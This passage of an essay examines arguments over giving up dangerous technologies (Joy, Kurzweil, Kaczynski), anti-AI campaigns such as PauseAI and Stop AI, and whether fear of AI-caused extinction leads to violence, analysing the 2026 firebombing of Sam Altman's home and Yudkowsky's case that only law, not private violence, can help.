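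Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy that the dangers were real and often defended him against people who called them impossible, but he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology, for example, resulted from a trend towards smaller parts in every kind of technology, so no one could cancel it as a single project. He thought a broad ban would drive research underground, leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people, and abandon millions of people with cancer and other diseases.

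Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Nanotechnologists could agree, for instance, never to build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. They could also require any self-copying machine to get its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Regulators, police surveillance and technical defences would deal with any remaining threats. He took some comfort from the example of computer viruses. He estimated that the harm they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks, because defences had improved along with the viruses.

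That comparison is weaker than it looks, because programmers improved their defences by learning from thousands of attacks, and nobody can learn from an attack that kills everyone. Kurzweil replied that people would take far more care with a lethal threat, which is plausible but hard to check in advance. His warning about driving research underground applies less to the largest AI projects than to small laboratories. Governments could probably find those projects as long as they needed data centres that use as much electricity as a city, which are harder to hide than a small laboratory.

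### The inseparability test

In the same article, Kurzweil quoted "one observer" who argued that the good parts of technology can't be separated from the bad. The observer's example was medicine, which depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on expensive equipment that only a rich, technologically advanced society can supply. Kurzweil then revealed, much as he had in his book, that the observer was Kaczynski. He agreed with Kaczynski that the benefits and risks of technology are deeply entangled, but drew the opposite conclusion because he thought the benefits were larger than the risks.

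Kurzweil's own proposals show that he accepted only a weak version of the claim that technology's good and bad parts can't be separated. If nanotechnologists can give up self-copying machines and still make useful materials, people can separate at least some of the bad from the good. The same seems to be true of AI. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can help chemists find new drugs, but it cannot run a company or hack into a company's computers.

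Even with this separation, halting general-purpose models would probably delay some discoveries, since the model behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was general-purpose. Joy pointed out that inspection becomes harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one, and the same chips can train a forbidden model or forecast the weather. These are good reasons to expect a ban to be imperfect and have significant drawbacks, but Kaczynski's argument depends on the much stronger claim that keeping hospitals and railways makes dangerous AI unavoidable.

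People's answers to the inseparability claim show up in what they would give up:

| | What to give up | How |
|---|---|---|
| Kaczynski | All technology beyond what a small community can manage unaided, such as water wheels | Revolution, including violence |
| Anti-Tech Revolution | The whole technological system | Legal, non-violent action |
| Joy | Dangerous research in three fields | Treaties, inspections and a code of ethics |
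| PauseAI and Stop AI | The development of more powerful AI | Public campaigns for a halt |
| Kurzweil | Particular designs, such as machines that copy themselves in nature | Professional guidelines and regulation |

PauseAI wants developers to stop building more powerful AI until they can do so safely, while Stop AI wants a permanent ban. Neither demand would affect power stations, vaccines or existing computers. Anti-Tech Revolution, formerly called Anti-Tech Resistance, shares its name with Kaczynski's 2016 book and wants to dismantle the technological system. "Neo-Luddite" fairly describes that aim, but the group rejects Kaczynski's violence. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that PauseAI and Stop AI reflect "genuine public concern, not extremism", and warns that confusing such groups with violent extremists would harm policy and democratic debate.

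Critics have better evidence in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which, as The New Atlantis recalls, called for global limits on AI that countries would enforce by airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary. An airstrike could kill people and start a war, so this is not ordinary regulation. But it is still a proposal for governments to enforce a limit on one technology, as they have sometimes done with nuclear weapons. Someone who thought that modern technology had to be accepted or rejected as a whole would see no point in limiting AI alone.

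### Luddites who doubt the catastrophe

Some of the AI industry's fiercest critics call themselves Luddites and do not believe that AI will cause extinction. The journalist Brian Merchant wrote a book about the original Luddites and has a newsletter, both called *Blood in the Machine*, and he signs off the newsletter with "hammers up". In the Carnegie Endowment podcast *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he draws on interviews with hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. He sees this disruption as part of an old struggle for power, in which bosses use new technology to make workers less skilled and less secure.

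This is closer to what the Luddites wanted than anything in Kaczynski. According to the Lowy Institute, they were skilled workers who first asked for negotiation, regulation and protection, and some broke machines only after those requests repeatedly failed. Kaczynski thought such requests were useless.

After Coxon's resignation, Merchant (2026) stated flatly in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that AI would not exterminate the human race. He thought the idea might still strengthen the movement against big technology companies, whose actual conduct he considers bad enough. A day later, in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say* (2026), he asked how much of the talk was "doom marketing", meant to make the companies' products seem powerful, and why anyone who believed it would keep building them. Coxon had denied that it was a stunt, saying that executives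 sounded calmer in the press than in private, whereas a marketing campaign would require the opposite. This account comes from one former employee and bears on whether the executives are sincere, not on whether they are right.

Merchant's complaint overlaps with what Kaczynski wrote in paragraphs 174 and 175 about superfluous workers and narrower jobs, but Merchant thinks workers can organise and win better terms. An AI safety researcher at Anthropic may think Merchant is wrong about extinction and still agree with him that people can change how companies use AI, which Kaczynski denied.

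## Whether belief in AI catastrophe leads to violence

Some critics of AI safety say that fear of human extinction leads to violence. They may mean that anyone who expects AI to kill everyone would have to endorse violence to be consistent, or that warnings of extinction make some people violent, whether or not the warnings logically justify it. Even if the first claim were true, nearly everyone who believed the warnings could remain peaceful.

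### The incidents of 2026

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set an outside gate on fire but injured no one. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, the same day. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), prosecutors say that he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. Investigators reportedly found writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

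Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported in May, and he also faces federal charges. San Francisco's district attorney called the attack an attempt on Altman's life, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack* (2026). Moreno-Gama's public defender called it "a property crime at best" and said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Police had also begun to investigate whether a woman who phoned his hotel had helped him, Maxwell reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). No court had ruled on what he did or why by the July hearing, when a judge set August 19 for the preliminary hearing, where prosecutors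 must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

Four days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data center in his district, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Around the same time, police in Rome detained an anarcho-primitivist, someone who wants to abolish industrial civilisation, for allegedly planning terrorist acts under Kaczynski's influence. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that the suspect allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers.

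Of these cases, only the one in Rome has a documented link to Kaczynski, and only Moreno-Gama's has a documented link to fear of extinction. Lubrano reports that Moreno-Gama was inspired by Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Mangione had posted a partly admiring review of Kaczynski's manifesto online, so there may be a weak indirect link. The Indianapolis note doesn't indicate a link to either Kaczynski or fear of extinction, and people oppose data centers for many reasons, including electricity prices, water use and noise. There was also gunfire near Altman's home two days after the firebombing, but the time and place alone don't establish a motive.

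### The argument from catastrophe to violence

Critics call people who expect an AI catastrophe "doomers". Alexander Campbell put the charge against them into the title of an essay, *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence*. A milder version, which often comes up in online debates, doesn't recommend violence but says that people who predict extinction and won't even discuss violence are being inconsistent. Both versions need something like these premises:

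1. AI will probably cause a catastrophe unless someone stops it.
2. Lawful ways of stopping it have failed.
3. A violent attack would make the catastrophe less likely.
4. No moral rule forbids the attack.

Many AI safety writers accept the first premise, or at least think a catastrophe is likely enough to worry about. Eliezer Yudkowsky does, and he answered the argument after the attack on Altman in his essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He first objects to critics who reverse the argument and treat its violent conclusion as a reason to think AI must be safe. He is right that this is a fallacy. The possibility that a belief might lead someone to do something terrible is a reason to express it carefully, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false.

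Yudkowsky uses the example of nuclear weapons to answer the claim that lawful means have failed. In 1945 many people feared that if every country acquired them, someone would eventually use them. They built a coalition and then an international system to limit the spread of the weapons, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove that they were serious. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in that system despite hating each other. Yudkowsky also says he told supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centers that AI in another country would be just as dangerous. They later added a restriction on chip exports, and he was surprised at how sensible politicians could be.

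These examples show that lawful means can work, but they may not reassure someone who expects catastrophe within a few years. The main nuclear treaty took more than two decades to agree. To someone who thinks there is little time left, a campaign that hasn't succeeded yet looks much like one that has failed. A good reply to the argument must therefore also persuade people who have lost hope in politics.

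Yudkowsky's main reply is that an attack would not help. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the company down, he writes, its owners would replace him, and if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go elsewhere. Ruining one company would not reduce the number of AI chips, since its rivals would buy the ones it no longer could. Preventing one coal-fired power station from being built keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, but shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay the same outcome slightly, not save 5% of humanity. Being more certain of the danger would not make an attack useful, he argues, just as a parent's certainty that a child has cancer does not make it useful to kill puppies.

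Anyone who argues that even a slight delay is worth something when everyone's life is at stake also has to count the harm an attack does to the prospects of a law or treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, that a treaty would reduce this to 2%, and that governments have a 20% chance of agreeing to one. If an attack made the idea of a treaty disreputable and lowered that chance to 19%, it would raise the risk of extinction by 0.08 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 6.4 million deaths in a world of eight billion people. The attacker would have to be confident that a short delay at one company outweighed this, and would have no good way of knowing.

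How much damage violence does to a cause is less clear than Yudkowsky suggests. He says that factions which abandon their morals lose public sympathy and then fail. A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues combined experiments in which people read news articles about violent or nonviolent protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the protesters' cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. The experiments are therefore better evidence that violence loses the benefit of nonviolent protest than that it always backfires. They also covered only protests, and readers may react much more strongly to an attempt to kill someone.

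Moreno-Gama allegedly had another purpose. According to Lubrano, he wrote that if he was going to encourage others to kill, he had to set an example and show that he was sincere. Replacing the victim would not defeat that plan, because its purpose was to send a message. But nobody seriously doubted that some people fear AI, and an attacker's sincerity is no evidence that the fear is justified. Kaczynski used violence similarly, and wrote in paragraph 96 of his manifesto that he had killed people to get his message before the public. He got the attention he wanted, and people still read him, but industrial society has grown enormously since.

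The moral premise matters most if someone finds an attack that would work, because a reply that relies only on ineffectiveness gives no reason to reject that attack. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay were uneasy that he spent so long on whether terrorism works. He had addressed this in 2008 in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which argues that human brains are good at inventing noble reasons for harmful acts, so people should keep to rules such as the one against killing even when they think they have found an exception. This is a better reply than the one about replaceable executives because it doesn't depend on a forecast, though someone who simply believes that murder is wrong needs neither argument.

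### Private violence and the enforcement of a treaty

Yudkowsky is an awkward person to make this case, because many readers took the airstrikes in his 2023 *Time* article as a call for violence. In an earlier reply, reposted as *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he accepts that his treaty would ultimately be enforced with guns and airstrikes, and says he admitted this so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty wasn't worth it. But he distinguishes lawful from unlawful force, and thinks blurring the two "may even encourage actual terrorism".

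In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky argues that lawful force should be predictable and avoidable, and should come from a short list of known sources. Under his proposed treaty, countries would gather the most powerful AI chips in a limited number of data centers under international supervision. A company could avoid force by following the treaty's rules, but an executive has no similar way to avoid violence from a stranger who has privately decided that executives deserve to die. Yudkowsky admits that laws can be terribly unjust, but he thinks people are still better off when they know how to avoid punishment.

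| | Private attack | Treaty enforcement | Kaczynski's revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses force? | An individual or small group | States | Revolutionaries |
| How can people avoid it? | They cannot know | By obeying published limits | They cannot, since everyone depends on the system |
| What is it meant to stop? | A person, company or project | AI beyond an agreed limit | Industrial society |

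The distinction is weakest for countries that never sign the treaty. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, debated the *Time* article with John Alioto in April 2026. Alioto considered it violent rhetoric, while Shapira thought it had the same structure as any proposal for international law. They also discussed the article's lack of an exception for countries outside the treaty. Under the United Nations Charter, states may generally use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Without either justification, bombing a data center in a country that had not signed would be an act of war, even if the attackers had clearly published their rules.

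Lawful force is not necessarily smaller or more humane than private violence. The *Time* article accepted some risk of nuclear war, which could kill far more people than any firebomb. Critics can reasonably call that reckless, but they are then objecting to a foreign policy that voters and governments can debate and reject. That objection gives them no grounds to say that the article's author wants private citizens to attack anyone. Kaczynski's revolution, by contrast, gave people no way to comply, because he wanted to destroy the system that fed them.

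### Whether warnings make people violent

Terrorism researchers study what draws people into violence, whether or not their reasoning is sound. They define anti-technology extremism as violence, or support for violence, against technology and the people who build it. Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, identifies three kinds of threat that such extremists see in technology: to people's livelihoods, to their identity, and to human survival. They tend to see technology as a single "mega-machine", much as Kaczynski did. They attack both infrastructure and people. In early 2026, for example, a German group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity.

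Lubrano regards the attack on Altman as one more step in a quiet escalation. That may be correct, but escalation is hard to measure because, as Lubrano also points out, nobody has compiled a comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks. Existing databases often misclassify them, and have frequently listed even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Without a consistent count over time, several incidents in one month could reflect a rising trend, a coincidence or closer attention from reporters.

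A theoretical study that Lubrano cites tries to explain why AI in particular might provoke violence. When an algorithm refuses someone's benefits, for example, there may be no official who made that decision. The study suggests that people who cannot find anyone responsible may turn on whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a councillor who voted for a data center. The targets of April 2026 fit this theory well, but they cannot test it, because the study used those incidents, along with historical comparisons, to build the theory. The study also does not claim to predict how often attacks will happen.

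*Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), which studies how extremists use the internet, calls Kaczynski the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism. The article separates extremists whose whole aim is to destroy technology, or one type of it such as AI, from those who add hostility to technology to some other ideology. A follower of Kaczynski and someone who turned violent over AI alone would therefore fall into the same group. This grouping may be sensible for police who protect data centers, but it is less helpful for finding causes, because the two would have different beliefs, probably from different sources.

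GNET also cites a survey-based finding of a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This is the closest thing to statistical evidence for the critics' claim, but the fear may lead people to support violence, or a general distrust of institutions may lead to both. Fear of technology also includes worries about jobs and surveillance, and supporting violence in a survey is very different from committing it. The rest of the article relies on selected examples of people and online content. These can show how someone might become radicalised, but not how many others saw the same material and did nothing.

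If ten of the 200,000 followers of the Rome suspect's Instagram page became violent, that would be one in 20,000, so following the page would be a very poor way to identify an attacker. A small effect could still be serious. If warnings about AI raised the rate of violence from one person in a million to two, no survey would detect it, but among 100 million worried people it would mean 100 more attackers. A handful of incidents is too few to show whether the true effect is zero or something of that size.

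Some people blame apocalyptic warnings, plausibly, because someone who hears that everyone will soon die may feel that ordinary limits no longer apply. Moreno-Gama's alleged writings fit that pattern. Others blame the AI industry for repeatedly describing enormous disruption as inevitable. Research on political violence gives this view some support, since people are more likely to turn to violence when they see a serious harm and no legitimate way to prevent it. An executive conveys both by saying that AI will take people's jobs and that no one can stop it.

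The two views are more compatible than their supporters tend to admit. The argument for violence assumes that a catastrophe is coming and that lawful means are useless. Warnings of extinction support the first premise, and claims of inevitability support the second. People inside AI companies have conveyed both messages. If this is right, the most dangerous warning is one that predicts extinction and offers no useful response. In his essay, Yudkowsky warns of extinction as bluntly as anyone, but he also gives readers a treaty to support and argues at length that private violence would not help.

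Moreno-Gama's case cannot show whether belief in AI catastrophe leads to violence. His fear of extinction, his reported admiration for Mangione and his alleged psychosis may all have contributed, and any of them might have mattered little without the others. If he was psychotic, his beliefs could still have affected which target he chose, but his case would be a poor guide to how the same beliefs affect most people.

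### How the campaigns responded

PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence, although Stop AI practises civil disobedience and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its founders. The group said that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had told the police it feared for the safety of AI developers. The case shows that a campaign can attract someone its members come to regard as dangerous. Members may notice a change in someone before anyone else does, so the police might want such groups to trust them.

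Moreno-Gama had some contact with PauseAI through its Discord server, an online chat forum. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had heard that both PauseAI and Stop AI rejected Moreno-Gama's open interest in violence, though this is hearsay. Contact with a public forum does not show that the group encouraged him, and he could have joined because of beliefs he already held. Blaming PauseAI would require evidence that its members or material moved him closer to violence. Messages from before and after he joined would be far more informative than the fact that he joined.

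Lubrano wants better protection for executives, researchers and infrastructure, but warns against confusing extremists with people who call for regulation or raise concerns about extinction. If the authorities ignore or repress lawful critics, or treat them all as possible terrorists, they could add to the grievances that extremists exploit. This would also make the claim that lawful means have failed more believable.

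Reports that Anthropic monitors activists have raised the same worry about companies. AI companies need to look for threats, given the list of names and addresses that prosecutors say Moreno-Gama was carrying. Most campaigners would accept a security team that searches for threats against staff and passes credible ones to the police. Keeping files on people because they attend protests or criticise the company is much harder to justify. Very few critics attack anyone, so nearly everyone in those files would be harmless.
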